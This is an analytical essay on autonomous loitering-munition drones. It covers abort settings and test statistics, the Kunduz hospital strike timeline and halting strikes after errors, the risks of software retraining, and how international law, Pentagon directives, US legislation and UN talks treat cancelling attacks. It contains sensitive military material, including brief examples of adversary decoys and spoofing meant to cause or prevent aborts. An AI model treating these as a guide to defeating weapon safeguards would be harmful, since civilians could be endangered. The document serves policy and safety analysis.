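Suppose drones begin 1,000 attacks, 950 on valid targets and 50 on wrong ones. A lenient setting aborts 2% of the valid attacks and 50% of the wrong ones, while a strict setting aborts 12% of the valid attacks and 90% of the wrong ones.

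| Setting | Valid attacks lost | Wrong attacks stopped | Wrong attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| Strict | 114 | 45 | 5 |

The strict setting prevents 20 more wrong strikes and loses 95 more valid attacks, or 4.75 for each wrong strike prevented. With *C* = 20*B*, this is clearly worthwhile. If users can adjust the fail-safes before launch, a unit that has just lost several drones to false aborts may still switch to the lenient setting. It would then be acting as if *C* were less than 4.75*B*, perhaps without anyone having decided that.

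Work warns that requiring too much human control could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. One of his examples is an American bomb that releases 40 small sensor-guided warheads over a group of vehicles that a person has selected. The warheads strike within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 people. An automatic abort needs no extra staff, so this objection applies to it less. But commanders might also stop using a guided weapon that kept aborting valid attacks.

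A missed abort can also harm the attacker. The Kyiv Independent reports that the stray drones in Latvia set off a political crisis that ended with the prime minister announcing her resignation, and that Baltic officials feared further incidents would reduce public support for Ukraine. A government that relies on its neighbours' help therefore has a military reason to accept some false aborts.

### What tests would have to measure

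A useful test would report how many wrong attacks the weapon fails to stop, how many valid attacks it aborts, and how long each abort takes. The first two figures should be read together, because a weapon that aborts every attack never hits a wrong target. The slowest aborts matter more than the average. If an abort takes 3 seconds on average but one in twenty takes 8, the slow ones may come too late to protect the people at the target.

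Testers need many trials to show that a weapon rarely misses an error. If it aborts all 59 test attacks on wrong targets, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of such errors. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. The trials also have to vary, because a weapon that aborts 300 attacks on the same bus on a clear day may still fail to abort an attack on an ambulance in the rain.

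An enemy will try to cause both wrongful aborts and missed ones, so the tests should include jamming, slow spoofing and decoys. Soldiers might paint a red cross on an army truck to trigger an abort, or put a heater in a wooden tank to prevent one. Testers would also need to record where the weapon or its debris lands and whether a disarmed warhead stays safe on impact.

No armed force or manufacturer appears to have published such results for an autonomous weapon. Work says that weapons with autonomous functions have been reliable and safe for eight decades, but he gives no rates for missed errors or false aborts, even from the LOCAAS tests. Armed forces have good reason to keep some results secret, because an enemy who knows which signals trigger an abort can imitate them. But they could publish how often a weapon failed to abort an attack on a bus or ambulance without revealing how it recognises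 one.

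## After the first wrong strike: halting an attack and correcting the system

If an error gets past the operator and the weapon's own checks, the people who were hit may be the first to notice it. An attack may consist of many shots, and other weapons may be about to make the same mistake, so a report from the victims can still save lives after the first strike if it reaches someone who can stop the attack.

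### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). People chose the target and fired the guns, so the attack was not autonomous. It is relevant here because both the US military and MSF have published detailed timelines of it.

The military already knew where the hospital was. MSF (2015) says in its own review that it emailed the correct coordinates to the US Department of Defense and the US Army in Kabul four days before the strike, and that both confirmed receipt. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), at least 35 people had received the location by email, and the hospital had been on the no-strike list for almost a year. But the gunship took off 69 minutes early without the usual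 briefing, and a communications system on board failed before an email with the protected sites reached the crew.

The Americans meant to strike a government compound that they believed the Taliban held, about 400 metres from the hospital. An air controller on the ground gave the crew the compound's coordinates. The crew had just moved away from a threat on the ground, which made their sensors less accurate, and the camera pointed at an empty field. They searched nearby and found a large compound 300 metres to the south, which was the hospital.

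Later, when the aircraft was directly overhead, the same coordinates led the camera to the right compound. The crew now had two possible targets and asked for a description. The controller, who could not see the target, described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on its north side. The hospital roughly matched, so the crew turned the sensors back to it.

The crew had 68 minutes between first seeing the hospital and opening fire. One minute before the first shot, they sent a headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to hit, but nobody there acknowledged or plotted them. Software could have compared the coordinates with the no-strike list as soon as they arrived.

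| Time | American account | MSF's account | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire | The attack begins between 02:00 and 02:08 | Roughly |
| 02:19 | MSF phones a military headquarters | The same | Yes |
| 02:25 or 02:33 | The headquarters realises that the gunship is hitting the hospital (the investigation gives both times) | No information | – |
| 02:32 | No information | MSF phones a UN liaison officer and a contact at the Department of Defense | – |
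| 02:37 | The gunship fires its last round at the hospital | The attack is still going on | No |
| 02:38 | The controller tells the crew to cease fire | The attack is still going on | No |
| 02:56 | The attack is over | MSF sends a text message insisting that the strikes stop | No |
| 03:00 to 03:15 | The attack is over | The attack ends | No, the gap is 22 to 37 minutes |

The times in the American report come from the aircraft's recordings, which are better evidence of when the last shot was fired than the memories of people under fire. MSF's phone log records exactly when its staff called, but its later entries show only that people in Kabul and New York believed the attack was continuing. They may have believed this because the gunship stayed overhead after it stopped firing and the hospital was burning. Many of the times in the published radio transcript are blacked out, so outsiders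 cannot fully check the American account. The American report also cites a UN report that the firing lasted 30 minutes after MSF's first warning, until about 02:49.

The American investigation counted at least 30 dead. MSF (2016) later put the number at 42, including 14 members of its staff.

### Nineteen minutes from the first call to the order

The officer who took MSF's call at 02:19 told his operations centre, which radioed the gunship. But the centre assumed the crew was firing at the right compound. It asked whether any fire was affecting the hospital "to the south", and the crew answered that all of it was landing in and around the T-shaped building they had been told to hit. Neither side realised the T-shaped building was the hospital. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the gunship kept firing for eight more minutes.

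An order to stop would have worked even though the two sides had different buildings in mind. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says it was unclear at first who was attacking the hospital, because there was fighting around the city. That was a good reason to ask questions, but the crew could have stopped firing while they answered them. A five-minute pause would probably have done little harm. The gunship had recently refuelled. The Afghan convoy it was supporting was on its way to the target, but it had been about 5 km away when the firing began, and the investigators found no sign that anyone was attacking it.

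The order to stop finally went from the headquarters to the ground commander, then to the controller, then to the crew, arriving a minute after the last round had hit the hospital. One round was still stuck in an overheated gun, and the crew fired it into an open field.

The gunship fired 211 rounds in about 30 minutes, or about seven a minute. If it fired at a steady rate, about 125 of those rounds came after MSF's first call. The accounts do not show how many people an earlier halt would have saved. Staff told MSF that the first strikes hit the intensive care unit, but also that gunfire later hit people running from the building.

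Whoever answers such a call therefore needs authority to order a pause before knowing exactly what has happened. An enemy could phone in false reports, but the damage would be limited if each pause lasted only until staff had compared the caller's location with the coordinates under attack. Callers also need one number that works, whereas MSF tried the Red Cross, the UN, the NATO mission in Afghanistan, the Afghan interior ministry and Washington.

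At 02:52, the NATO mission texted MSF that it still did not know what had happened. If the American times are right, the gunship had stopped firing 15 minutes earlier, and nobody had told the people at the hospital. Many stayed in hiding until about 04:00. Survivors need to know when an attack is over so that they can look for the wounded.

### When many weapons share one mistake

Because a loitering munition can hit only one target, any further harm comes from other weapons with the same fault.

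Suppose 100 human crews each encounter the same type of green bus, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for an army truck. About one crew will attack. If 100 drones instead run identical software that has learned to treat the bus's shape as a sign of an army truck, nearly all of them may attack, because every copy gives the same image the same label. Differences in distance, light and angle will keep some drones from making the mistake, but the drones lack the varied experience that makes one crew hesitate where another would fire. Buying drones from two manufacturers may not help much if both trained their software on the same pictures.

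The second Patriot shootdown in 2003, 11 days after the first, suggests that people can also repeat a mistake when they share equipment and procedures.

The harm that follows the first report depends on how quickly commanders can halt the whole fleet. If a force carries out 1,000 strikes a day and 1% are wrong, a halt that takes six hours costs:

> 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 wrong strikes a day
>
> 10 × 6/24 = 2.5 wrong strikes, on average, before the halt

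If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong strike in those six hours is about 8%. Halting the attack within half an hour would reduce the average number of wrong strikes to 0.2.

Software errors often cluster at certain times of day. If the green buses run only from six in the morning until noon, all ten wrong strikes may fall in those hours. A halt at noon would then prevent none of that day's errors, even if the first report came at six.

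The calculation also starts only when a report arrives. If one wrong strike in four leads to a report that reaches the right office, commanders will first hear of an error after four wrong strikes, on average. At ten wrong strikes a day, that takes almost ten hours. After Kunduz, the American commander approved a recommendation to review every strike on a building. Such reviews could reveal errors when no survivor has a phone or knows whom to call.

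To halt the right weapons, staff need a list of which software version each one carries. They may not have to ground every weapon. If the software misidentifies buses, they could still allow attacks on warships, or require a person to approve each attack on a vehicle. Drones already in the air without a receiver will continue their attacks.

### The repair cycle

Suppose a drone has hit a green bus and a local hospital reports the strike. The report must include the place and time so that staff can work out which weapon hit the bus. They suspend attacks on vehicles by all drones running the same software, then collect the flight plan, the settings and any images the drone sent back.

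Next, engineers look for the cause by running those images through the same software version. If it labels the bus an army truck, they need to correct the software, perhaps by retraining it with several hundred pictures of such buses. If it labels the bus correctly, the fault may be in the search area, the navigation or a target profile that includes buses, and retraining would not fix it.

Engineers then test the new version on the bus and on everything the old version got right. Finally, they install it, ideally first on a few drones whose attacks need human approval and then on the rest of the fleet.

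The Kunduz investigation shows how long even a change in procedure can take. The investigators sent interim recommendations 21 days after the attack, and by day 25 two headquarters had added the no-strike list to their planning process. The investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and completed the full report on day 39. The commander approved it on day 49, and it was published nearly seven months after the attack.

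The early change was sensible but might not have prevented the attack. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that no specific plan covered operations that night, so staff had no new planning document to attach the list to. The crew would still have needed a way to receive the list in the air.

Equipment can take longer to fix. The improved JDAM bombs reached Ukraine about three months after jamming made the first ones miss. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine one to two months after Minab. None of these cases involved retraining recognition software, so they give only a rough idea of how long that would take.

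Changing how people work can reduce civilian casualties. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, examined the measures that international forces in Afghanistan introduced from 2009 to protect civilians. For example, planners began to study normal daily life in an area before an attack. CNA concluded that civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions.

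But people forget rules and move to other posts. The Kunduz investigators found that many commands had trouble explaining when they could use force, although all of them had given training on it. Software has an advantage here because a good correction reaches every copy and stays until somebody changes it.

### Fast updates and new errors

Engineers may be able to retrain a drone's model overnight and can copy the new version onto the drone between two flights, but it is much harder to know what else the retraining has changed. A neural network uses many of the same internal values to recognise buses, vans and ambulances, so adjusting them for one vehicle can change how it classifies the others.

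Suppose 100 green buses and 1,000 delivery vans use a road. The old software mistakes 20% of the buses and 1% of the vans for army trucks. After an update, it mistakes only 2% of the buses but 4% of the vans.

| Software | Buses misidentified | Vans misidentified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Updated | 2 | 40 | 42 |

Engineers who tested only the buses would report that they had cut errors by nine-tenths, while the drone had become more dangerous to civilians.

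A proper retest has to cover every kind of object that matters. If each kind of civilian vehicle needs the roughly 300 trials calculated earlier, 20 kinds need 6,000. Software that processes 38 frames a second could run those trials on recorded images in under three minutes, while test flights would take 300 days at 20 a day. Recorded images make frequent updates possible, but only if engineers already have enough varied pictures of each kind of vehicle, including pictures taken in rain, in dust and from the angles at which a drone attacks.

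CNA expects that traditional military testing will not suit autonomous systems that adapt over time. A certificate applies only to the version the testers examined. If a unit changes the model every evening, by the end of the week the unit may be using software that nobody has tested as a whole.

Armed forces have good reason to update quickly, because the enemy changes its decoys and jamming, and because leaving a known fault in place endangers civilians. But it is usually safer to restrict the weapon first, for instance by banning it from roads with buses, and to lift the restriction once the new version has passed its tests. Engineers should also keep the old version so they can reinstall it if the update is worse.

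### When a weapon destroys its own records

The gunship that carried out the Kunduz strike returned with its recordings. The ground commander told investigators he had believed that the Afghan convoy was under fire close to the target, but the video, radio transcript and tracking data showed that the convoy was about 9 km away when he authorised the strike. Without these records, the investigators would have had far less evidence against his account.

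Reviewers still need to examine recordings sceptically. Hours after the attack, an officer and a legal adviser reviewed the gunship's recording and concluded that the crew had followed procedure. The later investigators had the same recording, but they also visited the site and interviewed people on the ground and at the hospital.

A loitering munition usually destroys its camera and computer when it explodes. Investigators then lose any data it has not already transmitted, including the last images, the label and confidence score, the weapon's estimate of its position, and any warning it failed to act on. They may be unable to tell whether the drone misclassified the bus as an army truck, aimed at a real truck and missed, or was searching the wrong road because of spoofing. Each error needs a different repair. In Zaporizhzhia, too, experts could not tell whether the fatal drone had selected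 a target before it hit the wall.

The loss also distorts what engineers learn. Only drones that abort and return bring back complete records, so engineers could end up with thousands of images of correct and false aborts and hardly any of wrong strikes.

The attack can also destroy the victims' evidence. The fire in Kunduz burned much of the hospital's medical archive, and a month later MSF was still trying to identify seven bodies.

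Some records are easy to save. Before launch, a unit can store a copy of the software, the settings and the search area. During the dive, the drone can transmit a short summary with the label, score, position and software version. A 1,000-bit summary takes a tenth of a second to send on a link of 10,000 bits a second, whereas a 100-kilobyte picture takes 80 seconds. A second drone can film the attack from a distance.

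If jamming blocks all transmission, the weapon's data might still survive the explosion on a reinforced memory chip, but someone would have to find the chip, and in enemy territory the enemy might find it first. When a drone attacks alone in a jammed area, the people on the ground may be the only witnesses, and the force that launched it would have to be willing to accept reports from them.

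## What law and military policy require about cancelling an attack

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, a soldier who learns during an attack that the target is a school must stop. Lawyers disagree about whether armed forces must also choose weapons they can stop after launch. Governments have argued over the question in Washington and at the UN in Geneva but have not yet adopted a rule that settles it.

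### The duty in Article 57

Most of Article 57 deals with the time before an attack. Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. They may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

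Once an attack is under way, attackers must cancel or suspend it "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty says this duty falls mainly on the people carrying out the attack. The F-15E crew over Kosovo fulfilled this duty when they saw what looked like a church steeple and ditched their weapon. A crew with serious doubts can also suspend an attack while it checks, as the gunship crew over Kunduz could have done after MSF's first call.

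Russia and Ukraine have ratified the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. The ICRC considers the duty to cancel part of customary law, which binds every state, but its version of the customary rule is slightly weaker than the treaty. The customary rule requires armed forces to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, while the treaty's sentence on cancelling does not contain the word "feasible". This difference matters for a weapon that nobody can contact, because cancelling its attack may not be feasible.

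### What "feasible" and "becomes apparent" mean

A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military ones. Many states read "feasible" in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I the same way. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people with the authority and the "practical possibility" to do so.

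The British declaration makes sense for a pilot who has already dropped an ordinary bomb. But if no other law applied, an army could avoid the duty to cancel by building its drones without antennas, because a supervisor who saw a mistake would have no practical possibility of stopping them.

The rule on choosing weapons closes part of this gap because it applies before launch, when a commander may still have an alternative. If a unit has drones with and without a radio link, and both would do the job equally well, choosing one with a link is a feasible precaution, because operators could cancel the attack if they recognised in time that the target was a bus.

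Jamming makes it harder to choose between drones with a link and drones without one. If 40% of linked drones reach their targets and 80% of unlinked ones do, the commander needs ten linked drones to get four hits, but only five unlinked ones. The treaty does not specify whether it is reasonable to expect a commander to use five more drones to be able to call off an attack. A commander with hundreds in stock would have trouble claiming that using linked drones isn't feasible, while one with six could make a good case.

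A commander can choose only from the weapons the army has bought. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check during development whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could ask at that stage whether a receiver for cancellation commands would be practicable, but the article does not require them to reject weapons without one.

The phrase "becomes apparent" does not specify who has to notice. In Kunduz, the hospital's staff knew from the first shots what the gunship was hitting, but the order to cease fire reached the crew only after their last round. If the duty to cancel begins for each person only when that person notices the mistake, the crew may never have had it. However, Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. A force that takes this seriously has to organise its communications so that a warning reaches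 somebody who can act on it.

An autonomous drone's heat camera and colour camera may give conflicting readings of a target, but if the drone transmits nothing, no person sees the conflict. The law places duties on people, so on a narrow reading of the duty to cancel, the target's civilian character has not become apparent. An army would then have fewer duties the less information its weapons sent back, which is an odd result for a rule meant to protect civilians. That is a good reason to read the duty to cancel together with the duty of constant care.

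When a target must be verified also depends on what counts as one attack. If a drone searches for an hour and may strike anywhere in its area, a lawyer could treat the whole mission as the attack, so that the commander verifies the target once, before launch. If the attack begins only when the drone turns towards a particular vehicle, somebody would have to verify that vehicle, which nobody can do without a link to the drone. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which does not settle which reading is correct.

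### An hour of searching without a link

Suppose a drone spends an hour searching a village road for army trucks. It has no radio link, so nobody can view its camera feed or call it back. Its operators checked the road just before launch and found no civilian vehicles. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average, the chance that none arrives during the hour is about 1 in 400.

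Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, argue in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that the law does not require a person to be involved at the moment of attack. People make the legal judgements when they decide to use the weapon and set its limits. Even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may be lawful where there are no civilians, for instance against tanks in a remote desert. But a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would spare more civilians with no loss of military advantage.

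On this argument, the lack of a communications link does not make the drone illegal. But the commander knows before launch that civilian vehicles will almost certainly appear on the road, so he would need good test results showing that the software does not attack them. No armed force appears to have published such results for an autonomous weapon.

People who think judgement before launch is enough often point to missiles that nobody can recall, which armed forces have used lawfully for decades. Such a missile can fly for most of an hour, and a family may walk into the target building in that time. But its planners know which building it will hit and can study who goes in and out, whereas the planners of a drone that searches for targets have to judge every vehicle it might meet. The comparison works well for a short flight to a known target, but less well as the weapon searches for longer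 or over a wider area.

Sari observes that people do part of the selecting when they define a category of target. This supports the case for judgement before launch, since choosing "army trucks on this road between two and three o'clock" is a targeting decision. But such a decision can be bad. If farmers in the area drive old army trucks, the commander has chosen a category that includes civilians, and he has no chance to correct that choice after launching the drone.

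Trabucco and Heller's argument against a ban would support using the drone, even though it has no link, if it killed fewer civilians than a crew doing the same job. The argument is strong where the alternative is shelling the road, but tests on roads with similar traffic would be needed to show that the drone kills fewer civilians.

In a 2020 report published by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues would allow a weapon to operate unsupervised only if it attacks objects and other controls keep civilians away. By that standard, the drone would need supervision over the village road, because nothing keeps the buses off it, but might not need it over a closed military road behind a fence.

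The ICRC's 2021 position goes furthest. It calls for new rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be used only where there are no civilians, with limits on the type of target and on the length, area and scale of use. They would also need human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation". The drone would break at least two of these rules, because civilians use the road and nobody can deactivate the weapon.

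Article 57 is better read as making a way to stop the weapon one of the precautions a force must take when feasible. Where it isn't feasible, the commander needs much firmer grounds before launch for expecting that no civilian will be hit, and such grounds are hard to find when an attack involves an hour on a public road. Nothing in the article's wording requires every weapon to have a working link, and decades of accepted missile use count against reading in that requirement. The ICRC's request for a duty of timely deactivation could suggest that Article 57 doesn't already contain one, though the ICRC maintains that existing law limits autonomous weapons and that new rules would make those limits clear.

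### The Pentagon's directive

American policy is more specific about how weapons must behave. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. Its general standard requires designers to make sure people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. Four of its provisions concern stopping or correcting a weapon.

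| Subject | Requirement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of time and area | A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits must end it or get new input from an operator | Errors that occur inside the limits |
| Unintended behaviour | Designers must make it possible to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show it | Whether a person or software does this, and how fast |
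| Operator controls | Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Whether these work after launch |
| Reprogramming | Tests before fielding must show that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in time | How much time is acceptable |

None of this requires a radio link. A drone that nobody can reach can't get new input from an operator, so it has to end the engagement itself when it exceeds its time limit or leaves its area. The rule does not protect a bus that the software mistakes for an army truck twenty minutes into the drone's allotted hour, because the attack would be within the limits. It also doesn't help if spoofing has given the drone a false position.

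The Department of Defense includes the ability to intervene in its definition of only one group of weapons, those that are operator-supervised. Their operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so an override that comes too late does not meet the definition. But the department does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

The directive treats fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. For these missiles, judgement before launch is enough. The drone on the village road does not qualify as semi-autonomous, because "army trucks" is a general class and even a particular model of vehicle does not count as a specific group of targets. It is therefore an autonomous weapon, which three senior officials must approve before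 development and three before fielding. They must check, among other things, that its design and planned use take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects do not need this approval. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons. The design rules would still apply to those weapons, but the officials who normally verify compliance would not have checked them.

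Software updates also require testing to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. A new senior review is necessary only if changes to the algorithms, targets or surroundings are large enough to fall outside the earlier approval. If a unit retrains a model overnight to stop it attacking green buses, the change might not require a new review, even if the model now mistakes more delivery vans for army trucks.

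Outsiders can hardly judge how well these rules work. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports. Engineers would rely on such monitoring to find out that a drone had begun to misidentify buses. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The ten projects included surveillance and decision tools as well as target recognition,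 and some were at an early stage, so the answers do not prove that any weapon violates the directive. The division that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and no revised version appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

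The order itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives some idea of what a new directive would have to contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that an operator can turn away from an ambulance meets this definition. Because the memorandum sets no time by which correction must be possible, a drone whose makers can correct its software only after a strike, for the next mission, arguably meets it too.

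The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a manufacturer discovered that its drones mistake buses for army trucks, it could warn the Pentagon but could not ground the fleet without the government's approval. This protects soldiers from losing a weapon in the middle of a battle, but it also makes it more important for officials to respond quickly to such warnings.

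A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian casualties. He asked how the new directive would prevent both, and whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. He also wrote that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into hitting civilians to get the host country to close its bases to American forces.

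Gallego described the 2023 directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination". This is true of weapons with a supervisor and of weapons that end an engagement by themselves when they exceed their limits, but a person cannot necessarily call off every autonomous weapon the directive permits.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has insisted on human judgement "at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists similar phrases for Britain ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"). None of these phrases makes clear whether a drone needs a receiver so that an operator can cancel its attack.

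### The Senate proposal

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with more explicit requirements. The draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a method for intervention or termination, and have fail-safes that let a person take manual control. The weapons would also have to give their controllers enough data to monitor them and keep records of how they select targets, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

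Taken literally, these requirements would rule out the drone on the village road. An automatic timer might count as a method of termination, but nobody can supervise a drone that sends no data or take manual control of one that receives no commands. The Pentagon could argue that checks before launch count as supervision, and the bill's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", would allow that reading. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

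To comply with the record-keeping rule, a single-use drone would have to transmit its records before it explodes. The committee also wants a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, such as a drone that dives at a bus but breaks off in time. People with access to these reports could eventually learn how often aborts succeed.

The committee would also write the existing review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a directive. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure the weapons work against a resourceful enemy. Liang notes that the latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version of the bill covers many of the same issues in less detail and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon.

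Neither version had become law by mid-November. The Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its bill on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), dated 17 November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise that Congress might take up before its term ends. Both versions expire if Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027.

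The proposal might return even then. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee. He and another senator introduced the bill on which the committee based its text.

### The UN talks

The international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts agreed in September 2026 on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it should be binding. Press coverage has dealt mostly with that question and gives little information about whether the experts agreed that people must be able to intervene during an attack or deactivate a weapon after launch.

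The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal status. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's president said the members agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

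Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. This is compatible with the June memorandum, in which the American government promises controllable weapons but lets the Pentagon decide what makes a weapon controllable. In earlier submissions to the UN, Russia argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose how to keep its weapons under human control. If the Ukrainian experts are right about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, its operators controlled it only through what they programmed before launch.

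After the conference, the ICRC repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and for restrictions on the rest. It noted that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations, according to Anews. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said governments had adopted a "watered-down mandate", according to Yeni Şafak. It has similar aims to the ICRC but would also ban any weapon that people cannot meaningfully control. That ban would probably cover the drone on the village road, although a government could argue that an exact search area and a one-hour limit are a form of control.

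Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol even if the experts recommend one in 2028. Any protocol would bind only the states that joined it.
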